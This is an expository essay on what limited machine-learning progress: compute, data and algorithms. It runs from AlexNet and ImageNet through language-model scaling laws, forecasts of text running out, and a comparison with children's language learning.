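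Even text already on file could be hard to use. When Dekai Wu tried to repeat IBM's work in Hong Kong in 1992, the law already required the government to keep its proceedings in English and Chinese, but the clerks had stored them on obsolete tapes, in a word-processing format from a defunct company, with home-made codes for some of the Cantonese characters. Wu spent five months finding a machine to read the tapes and decoding the files.

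IBM is also the best test of whether prejudice against statistics was the real obstacle. Jelinek's group had no such prejudice from 1972 onwards and had a rich employer, yet it still took twelve years to recognise 5,000 words spoken with pauses. Other laboratories might have found useful methods sooner if Pierce and Chomsky had been less persuasive, but they would have met the same limits on memory and text. In translation, a lack of willingness held back work for a much shorter time. The French half of Hansard went unused at IBM for at most a few years, because the group was busy with speech.

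By 2000 the situation had reversed, and researchers had far more text than they used. Banko and Brill cited estimates of more than 500 billion readily accessible words on the web, yet researchers still usually trained their programs on a million or fewer. At one annual workshop on "very large corpora", the average size of the training sets reported had barely changed in five years. Banko and Brill blamed this partly on the cost of labelling and partly on the field's standard datasets, which let researchers compare methods but discouraged them from testing those methods on more text.

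## Image recognition in 2012

Computer vision had small standard datasets too. In the 2000s most collections held tens of thousands of labelled images. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group introduced in 2009, grew to more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. The group collected the photographs from the web and hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. In an annual contest that began in 2010, entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million of the photographs to tell 1,000 categories apart.

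In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a year or two most of the field had switched to neural networks.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton have credited compute, data and algorithms at different times. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), they described several new features of their network, but also expected better results simply from waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. In a note for a 2017 reprint, they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

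### What the contest results show

The contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several simple classifiers working on hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%.

The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million photographs. A single network that trained only on the contest's photographs scored 18.2%. The other teams had those photographs as well, so extra data can't explain that network's eight-point lead over the runner-up. The lead must have come from the network's design and the computing power used to train it, although the network may also have learned more from the same data.

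Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested the effects of hardware and data. They had spread AlexNet over two graphics chips, and a version with half as many filters (small pattern detectors, explained below) on one chip had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher. Training first on 15 million photographs, with one extra layer in the network, reduced the error from 18.2% to 16.6%. Doubling the hardware therefore reduced the error about as much as a twelvefold increase in data, which itself required more computing. This suggests that compute was scarcer than data in 2012. The comparison is rough, because the smaller network kept nearly as many parameters and the larger dataset came with a change of design.

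### How AlexNet learns

AlexNet has 60 million parameters in eight layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The first five are convolutional. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small grids of weights. The program lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight at that position and adds up the results. It then moves the filter along and repeats this. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 side by side gives a sum near zero where the brightness is even and a large sum where a dark area meets a lighter one to its right, so it detects vertical edges. AlexNet's filters start with random weights, and training determines what they detect.

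Using the same filter across the whole picture greatly reduces the number of parameters. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. If every unit in that layer had its own weight for each colour value of each pixel, the layer would need 44 billion weights.

Backpropagation calculates how to change each weight. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *a*, then multiplies the result by a weight *b*. The input is 2, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 3, so the middle value is 1 and the output is 3. The correct answer is 5, so the squared error is 4.

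The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. A small increase in the output reduces the squared error by about four times as much. Raising *b* raises the output by the same amount, because the middle value is 1, so the error falls at a rate of 4. Raising *a* raises the middle value by twice as much, and the output by three times that, so the error falls at a rate of 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. If the program changes each weight by a hundredth of its rate, *a* becomes 0.74 and *b* becomes 3.04. The output rises to about 4.5, and the squared error drops from 4 to 0.25. Because the calculation for each layer reuses the result from the layer above, one backward pass can find the rates for millions of weights.

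The same multiplication makes networks with many layers hard to train. Older networks passed each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve, whose slope became another factor in the product. One common curve has a slope of at most a quarter. Over eight layers, that can shrink the correction by a factor of 65,000 unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet instead used rectified linear units, which output zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself if it is positive. Their slope is 1 whenever the sum is positive. In a test on small pictures, a network with these units learned six times faster than one with the older kind.

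Overfitting was the other difficulty, since a network with 60 million parameters can memorise a lot about 1.2 million photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues cropped and mirrored the photographs to produce 2,048 versions of each. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed.

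### When each part became available

| Part of AlexNet | Date |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1960s and 1970s, popular from 1986 |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Graphics chips with a general programming language | 2007 |
| ImageNet | 2009, with a contest from 2010 |
| Rectified linear units in their modern form | 2010 |
| Dropout | 2012 |

Dropout came last, but the order doesn't show which part was scarce. The two newest methods, dropout and rectified units, each take only a few lines of code, and Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed an early convolutional network, had used rectified units in 1969. People could have tried either method decades earlier if they had been training networks large enough to need it.

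Chips fast enough for large neural networks took longer to arrive. In 1960 the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt warned that a larger network would soon overload a digital computer, in a passage quoted in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). Graphics processing units (GPUs), which were made for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once. But programmers who wanted to use them for anything else had to express the work as drawing operations until 2007, when the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a language for ordinary calculations. According to Thompson and colleagues, moving neural networks to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012.

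### Plain networks on a graphics card

Two years before AlexNet, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested how far faster hardware could take an old method. Their paper, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They used ordinary backpropagation to train networks without convolutional layers, rectified units or dropout. They stretched and rotated the digits differently on each pass, so the same image rarely appeared twice.

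The largest network had 12 million parameters and got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. Training took almost five days on a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than the computer's main processor, which would have needed about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

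The experiment shows that backpropagation could train a deep network without special help, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence that hardware matters more than methods. The new network beat the old record by only four digits in 10,000, which could easily be luck. The 0.40% record dated from 2003 and belonged to a convolutional network, so a better design had misclassified only five more digits seven years earlier, on much slower machines. The method also wasn't entirely old, since the technique for distorting the digits came from the same 2003 work.

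### A network from 1989 with modern methods

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters, and training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and repeated the training on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST. His version got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 102 for the original.

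Karpathy then updated the methods one at a time. Replacing the formula for measuring error eliminated mistakes on the training images but raised test mistakes to 87. A newer rule for adjusting the weights reduced test mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to add variety, reduced test mistakes to 43, and adding dropout and rectified units reduced them to 32. He also tried a larger training set with both the old and new methods.

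| Training images | Mistakes with 1989 methods | Mistakes with modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 54 | 24 |

Together the changes prevented 58 mistakes. In a Shapley split, which averages over the order of the changes, modern methods account for 40 of them and the extra data for 18. Karpathy similarly concluded in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) that new algorithms alone had halved the error, but that further gains required more data and longer training.

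Both improvements required more compute. The modern methods needed 80 passes through the images where the original had needed 23, which would have taken more than ten days on the 1989 workstation. Training on the larger set for 100 passes took about 30 times as many steps as the original run and would have taken three months on the workstation. More passes alone had not helped much. The largest single reduction in mistakes, from 72 to 43, came from shifting the images, which imitates a larger dataset.

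Some modern ideas didn't help at this size. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* points out that when Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer design that does very well in large models, it did worse than the 1989 design with the same amount of compute. Karpathy thought a time traveller to 1989 would soon run out of improvements without a bigger computer. His experiment also covered only ten kinds of digit, which is very different from recognising a thousand kinds of object.

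### Three hundred million photographs

For five years after AlexNet, networks grew deeper and chips got faster, but researchers kept training on the same million or so photographs. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested a much larger set, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had labelled the images using signals from the web, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

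They trained a 101-layer network on this collection and then on ImageNet. Its first guess was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone, a small gain from 250 times as many images. Accuracy at finding objects within a scene rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in images added about the same amount. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, found the same pattern in work that used photographs from Instagram.

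The experiment also shows why the effect of data is hard to separate from the effects of network size and computing power. On the object-finding task, the larger collection raised the score of a 152-layer network by 3 points but that of a 50-layer network by less than 2. An earlier group had seen little benefit from 100 million photographs, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small. Their own training took two months on 50 GPUs, and they ran out of time after four of ten planned passes through the data. By 2017, a laboratory could have far more pictures than it could fully use, and it is unclear how much more the same 300 million would have added with a bigger network and a finished training run.

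### How quickly the methods improved after 2012

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained about 15 well-known networks and counted the operations each one needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, the best design of 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as much arithmetic per pass. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, the compute requirement halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times better.

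The 44-fold figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the figure would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for reducing the size of the training steps often changed the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown thought that 44 probably understated total progress in methods, because it starts from AlexNet and so excludes the advance AlexNet itself made. Nobody knows how much compute the hand-designed systems of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether they could have matched it.

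The choice of target matters even more. An old network can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so better methods seem to save little compute. For a hard target, the old network might need an impractical amount, so nearly all of the progress seems to come from better methods.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tried to avoid this problem in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* by fitting a single formula to the accuracy, compute, data and year of about a hundred published networks. They estimated that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time reduces the requirement 650-fold, a 25-month one tenfold, and a 4-month one two-million-fold. The data are thus consistent with methods having improved about as fast as chips or enormously faster.

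Their Shapley splits vary with the period:

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | none |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 44% | 44% | 12% |

Data's share in the top row is zero because AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same photographs. A split of this kind can measure only the effect of inputs that changed, so it assigns nothing to ImageNet for the years in which everyone used it, even though the dataset may have made the whole period's progress possible.

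### The hardware lottery

These measurements treat compute and methods as separate. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that the two aren't separate, because an idea can succeed by suiting the available chips and software without being better than its rivals.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Most of their calculations can run in parallel, but an ordinary processor of the 1990s handled instructions largely one at a time and spent much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Symbolic AI suited the machines and programming languages of the day better. Several companies and universities built special computers for AI, but many were designed mainly for logic programs, and without a mass market they didn't last. GPUs succeeded because people bought them to play games. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google experiment used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, while an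 experiment a year later did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

If Hooker is right, a count of operations is a poor measure of how much compute researchers had, because the time those operations take depends on how well the method fits the chip. Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network ran more slowly on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, than on the laptop, because the network was tiny and processed one image at a time. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so their figures don't include speedups from methods that do the same arithmetic in a form that runs faster on a GPU.

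Chips also influenced network designs. Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet into two halves that communicated only at certain layers, because the whole network wouldn't fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one chip. Slow machines had also limited which designs researchers could discover. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, testing one change to LeCun's digit network on 60,000 images in 1993 took up to three weeks. Researchers instead compared designs on small samples and wrongly assumed that the best one would also be best on the full dataset. By 2019 computers could search through designs automatically, and one such search produced EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute used in the final training run, so they measured the benefit of the compute used in the search as algorithmic progress.

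For these reasons, the 65% that Erdil and Besiroglu credit to methods between AlexNet and ResNet-50 fairly describes how much those methods helped on GPUs, but it doesn't show that they would have helped as much on other machines.

Hooker's claim about losing ideas has less support. The essay's present-day example is capsule networks, a design meant to better recognize objects seen from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. This would make them slow to develop, but it doesn't show that they would have beaten convolutional networks on a more suitable chip, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the design behind today's language models, and has the same difficulty naming a better alternative.

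Researchers also have some influence over the hardware lottery. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, so this approach is realistic for a field with rich customers but would have been little help in 1995.

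The hardware lottery explains when AlexNet won better than why it won. GPUs let convolutional networks compete, but the networks then beat the hand-designed systems on accuracy, in a contest that did not score speed.

### Would AlexNet have worked in 2000?

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs. Together they averaged about a trillion operations a second, the figure Moravec gave in the 1970s for matching the brain. Cireşan and colleagues reported that their graphics card was 40 times as fast as a 2010 processor, and that a 2010 processor was at least 20 times as fast as those of the late 1990s, so one card did the work of about 800 of the older processors. Training AlexNet once on a single desktop computer of 2000 would have taken at least 24 years. A hundred such computers would have needed three months even if they had shared the work perfectly, which Cireşan and colleagues noted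 was hard because of communication delays.

The fastest computer in the world at the end of 2000 was ASCI White, which the US government used to simulate nuclear weapons. It ran about 5 trillion operations a second on a standard test. At that speed it could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in a little over a day, and at a tenth of that speed in 11 days. So the computing power existed, but the machine cost about $110 million, and a student with an unfashionable idea would not have been given time on it.

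In 2000, the 1.2 million photographs didn't exist in a usable form. Labelling them would have been affordable. Three people spending five seconds each on every picture would have taken 5,000 hours in total, or $50,000 at $10 an hour, although Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, didn't open until 2005. Finding enough varied pictures in a thousand categories would have been harder, since the photo-sharing site Flickr didn't open until 2004. A network with 60 million parameters, trained on the datasets researchers had in 2000, would mostly have memorised its examples, however fast the computer.

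The missing training methods were a smaller obstacle. Training might have taken several times longer without rectified linear units. The network would have overfitted more without dropout, but it beat the runner-up by eight percentage points, so it could have lost some accuracy and still won.

AlexNet would have worked in 2000 if a government laboratory had been given the program and the training photographs and had agreed to run it. Having only the program, only the photographs or only a pair of GPUs would not have been enough. Compute and data both limited university laboratories for most of the two decades after 1989. Compute became available first, with usable GPUs in 2007, and data followed with ImageNet in 2009.

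For the next three years, progress was limited because nobody had combined the photographs, the chips and neural networks. The winner of the 2010 contest had the photographs and could have bought the chips, but it used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 28.2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time they won in 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

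## Language models: trading computing power against text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, so it doesn't need people to label its training data, as they had to for ImageNet's photographs. By 2020 the web offered more text than developers had the compute to train on, so they had to choose between training a large model on a little text and a smaller model on a lot. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind recommended different balances two years apart. DeepMind's required much more text, which made it urgent to know when the text would run out.

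### What a language model minimises

A language model given the words "the ship" assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gives "sank" a probability of 0.25, and "sank" is the next token. The model's loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would have made the loss 0.69, and a probability of 1 would have made it zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the tokens.

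An average loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity (Jelinek's measure of difficulty) of e², or about 7.4. Predicting the next token is then about as hard as choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. The loss on ordinary text can't fall to zero, because the writer could often have chosen a different word.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

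loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the third by 18%.

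Increasing either the number of parameters or the amount of training text increases the compute needed for training. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Backpropagation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations in total.

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their results that DeepMind's largest language model, Gopher, was about four times too big for the compute used to train it. They then trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute. The middle rows of this table come from putting each model's size and amount of training text into the formula.

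| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Extra loss from finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from finite text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

This is good evidence because the prediction came before the test, although Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. The result also shows that Gopher was held back because DeepMind did not know how to divide its compute budget between parameters and text. Doubling Gopher's training text would have reduced the predicted loss by 0.044, while doubling its parameters would have reduced it by 0.011 for the same additional compute. DeepMind already had the text, since Chinchilla trained on the same collection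 as Gopher and did not get through all of it.

### Why the earlier rule favoured larger models

The earlier advice came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reported experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Larger models needed less text than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so the paper recommended training very large models and stopping long before the loss levelled off. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Several other large models of the time used about the same amount of text.

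Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues spread this reduction over about 130 billion tokens, so the learning rate was still high when their shorter runs ended.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the earlier result and then corrected one possible fault after another. If parameters and text should grow in the same proportion, the best model for ten times the compute should be √10, or about 3.2, times larger.

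| Set-up | Growth of the best model with ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 6.8-fold |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 5.1-fold |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 4.0-fold |
| Also reducing the learning rate to suit each run | 3.7-fold |
| Constant learning rate, with other settings tuned to each model size | 3.1-fold |

(Kaplan and colleagues' own figure of 5.5 includes a later correction that the first row leaves out.)

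The learning rate schedule mattered little, but the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, mattered more. The warm-up was the same length for every model, and small models needed extra text just to complete it. They therefore seemed to need a lot of text for their size, which made the need for text appear to grow slowly as models got larger. The other two faults also affected small models most. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) similarly attributes the discrepancy to the combination of leaving out some parameters and using small models.

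Avoiding the mistake required more careful experiments, not a bigger computer. Porian and colleagues got the right answer with models of at most 901 million parameters, smaller than the largest ones in the 2020 study. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes with each. Within each budget, an intermediate size did best, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. The best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly with the square root of the budget, so the ratio between them stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

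With D = 20N, training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP gives N² = 8.3 × 10²¹, so the model should have about 91 billion parameters and train on 1.8 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of N, a budget a hundred times larger allows ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
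| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 300 trillion |

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that it reflects real training runs and doesn't follow neatly from the fitted formula. For Gopher's budget, the constants above imply about 90. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. But the exact ratio hardly affects the loss. By the formula, a model with 90 tokens per parameter would have a loss less than 0.01 below Chinchilla's.

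Companies often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Under the 20-token rule, that budget would have called for about 4 trillion tokens. Overtraining therefore uses up text much faster than the table suggests.

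### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of public text written by people, and they revised the estimate in 2024. They began with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

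Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Based on experiments with filtered text, they assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of what remained after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the total by up to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives 306 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate already includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once, so the amount of different, usable text is probably closer to 100 trillion. Compute grows with the square of the text under the 20-token rule, so across that interval the stock would run out at between 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their own figure of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP corresponds to a stock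 of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues originally forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, assuming a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on more than that. By then, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than hand-picked collections, and that training on the same text several times does little harm. The revised forecast gave a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining models fivefold would move the date to 2027, and overtraining them a hundredfold would move it to 2025.

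The revised forecast has held up well so far. It assumed that the largest datasets would grow 2.4-fold a year. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, released in April 2024, that rate gives 36 trillion in April 2025. Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, that month. If the trend continued, the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027.

A projection based on compute gives a slightly later date. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra would be enough to train a model on 56 trillion tokens. Training on 300 trillion would require 29 times as much compute, which would take about two more years to reach at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports.

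Outsiders can't check this closely because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their datasets. Epoch AI lists one much larger dataset, of 150 trillion tokens, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But it lists only 23 trillion for a sister model released the same day, so the larger number may be an artefact of how it was estimated. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests smaller datasets. By the 20-token rule, those models would need at most 18 trillion tokens, though Anthropic may well overtrain its models too. Bengio and colleagues still said in February 2026 that data could slow progress before 2030.

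A shortage of general web text therefore did not limit the largest models up to 2025. Another trillion tokens would have made no difference to DeepMind in 2021 without money for the compute to train on them. Better text, or text about particular skills, could still have helped.

Developers could keep enlarging their models after the text ran out, but the formula predicts small gains. At 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, finite text adds 0.036 to the loss and finite model size adds 0.013, so even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.013. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model alone could match the gains from up to about a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off. These figures are rough because they extend the formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

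### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured how much repeated text is worth. They trained several hundred models and fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have had the same effect. If U is the amount of different text and R is the number of extra passes after the first, the equivalent amount is approximately

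U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training on a text four times helps a model about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much new text, so the first few repetitions are nearly as useful as new text. This agrees with Villalobos and colleagues' summary that repetition can make up for a 75% cut in the amount of text. Training on it 16 times helps about as much as 10.5 times as much new text, and no amount of repetition helps more than 16 times as much new text would.

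The formula can't be right for very long training, because it implies that another pass never does harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss on new text eventually rises as the model overfits. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this and left most of the overfitting runs out of their fit.

Kim and colleagues tested how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and as much compute as it could use. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, which under the 20-token rule is enough for only 10 million parameters. With the usual methods, making the model larger soon stopped helping, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75.

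They then strengthened weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages a model from memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this setting, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. With more and larger models, the estimated limit fell to 3.17.

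To express these gains as text, they worked out how much more of it the usual methods would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Best result from trained models | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times as much text | 2.29 times |
| Several models averaged | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The figures in the middle column are more reliable than the limit of 5.17, which depends on extending one fitted curve to infinitely many models and another to infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues also predict that the gains will persist with more text, but they tested only four amounts, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the stock of public text is nearly 200,000 times larger.

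Substituting compute for text also takes a great deal of compute. The 3.75-fold gain came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Training them for about sixteen passes through the text took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, or 10,000 times what the 20-token rule would use for 200 million tokens. Using 10,000 times the usual compute on 300 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10³² FLOP, which is some eight years away even if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Part of the saving takes less compute, since a single model with stronger weight decay achieved a twofold gain.

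Kim and colleagues report a larger gain from a more practical test, in which they further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. Eight models, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, scored 40.6% on mathematics tests when their predictions were averaged. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but part of the gain comes from better tuning. The single model used the settings of an earlier study, and changing only the number of examples per training step raised the score from training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

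AlexNet's winning entry had already used both weight decay and averaging, averaging seven networks. Developers of large language models had little reason to work on these methods while fresh text was plentiful, because a model trained on each page only once was unlikely to memorise it. Methods for using scarce text may therefore improve faster once companies need them, and past progress could be a poor guide to how much further they can improve.

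Van Duijn and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility of grokking. In some experiments, a network first memorises its examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to get new ones right. If language models did this, a developer could overcome a shortage of text by training for longer. The original experiments used small tasks with exact rules, such as addition on a clock face, where a network can find a short method that is always right. It is unclear whether anything similar would happen with ordinary prose.

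### How few words a child hears

Children learn language from far fewer words than any of these models. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 225 billion words and Llama 3 on about 11 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many as the child. A fivefold gain in data efficiency would still leave Llama 3 needing more than 20,000 times as many words as the child.

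Like the bird in Moravec's argument, the child proves that something is possible, in this case learning a language from 100 million words. The need for trillions of words therefore comes from how we train models, not from language itself. But a single missing idea may not explain the difference, because a child and a model differ in several other ways.

One difference is that children learn from more than words. They see what people are talking about, handle objects, and get answers when they speak. Sight can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind also learn to speak fluently. But they still touch things and talk to people, which a model doesn't do in pretraining.

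Children also benefit from evolution. The human genome could hold at most about 750 megabytes of information, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is too small to hold anything like a trained language model, so children more likely inherit a good way of learning. That would count as an algorithm, which supports the view that machine learning is missing ideas. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find it, so discovering such an idea might take a great deal of compute.

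The child and the model also learn different things. A 13-year-old can hold a conversation but can't answer questions on tax law in twenty languages. The model uses some of its additional text to learn facts that the child never learns. The first BabyLM competition supports this, because the best models trained on 100 million words did well on tests of English grammar. A fair comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn what a 13-year-old knows. That is certainly less than 11 trillion words, but nobody knows how much less.

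On Moravec's later estimate of 100 trillion operations a second, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²² operations in 13 years. That is roughly an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3, but the child hears less than a two-thousandth as many words. The brain therefore uses about 300 times as much computation per word, although much of it is for seeing, moving and everything else a child does. In having so much compute for so little text, a child is more like Kim and colleagues' models than like GPT-3.

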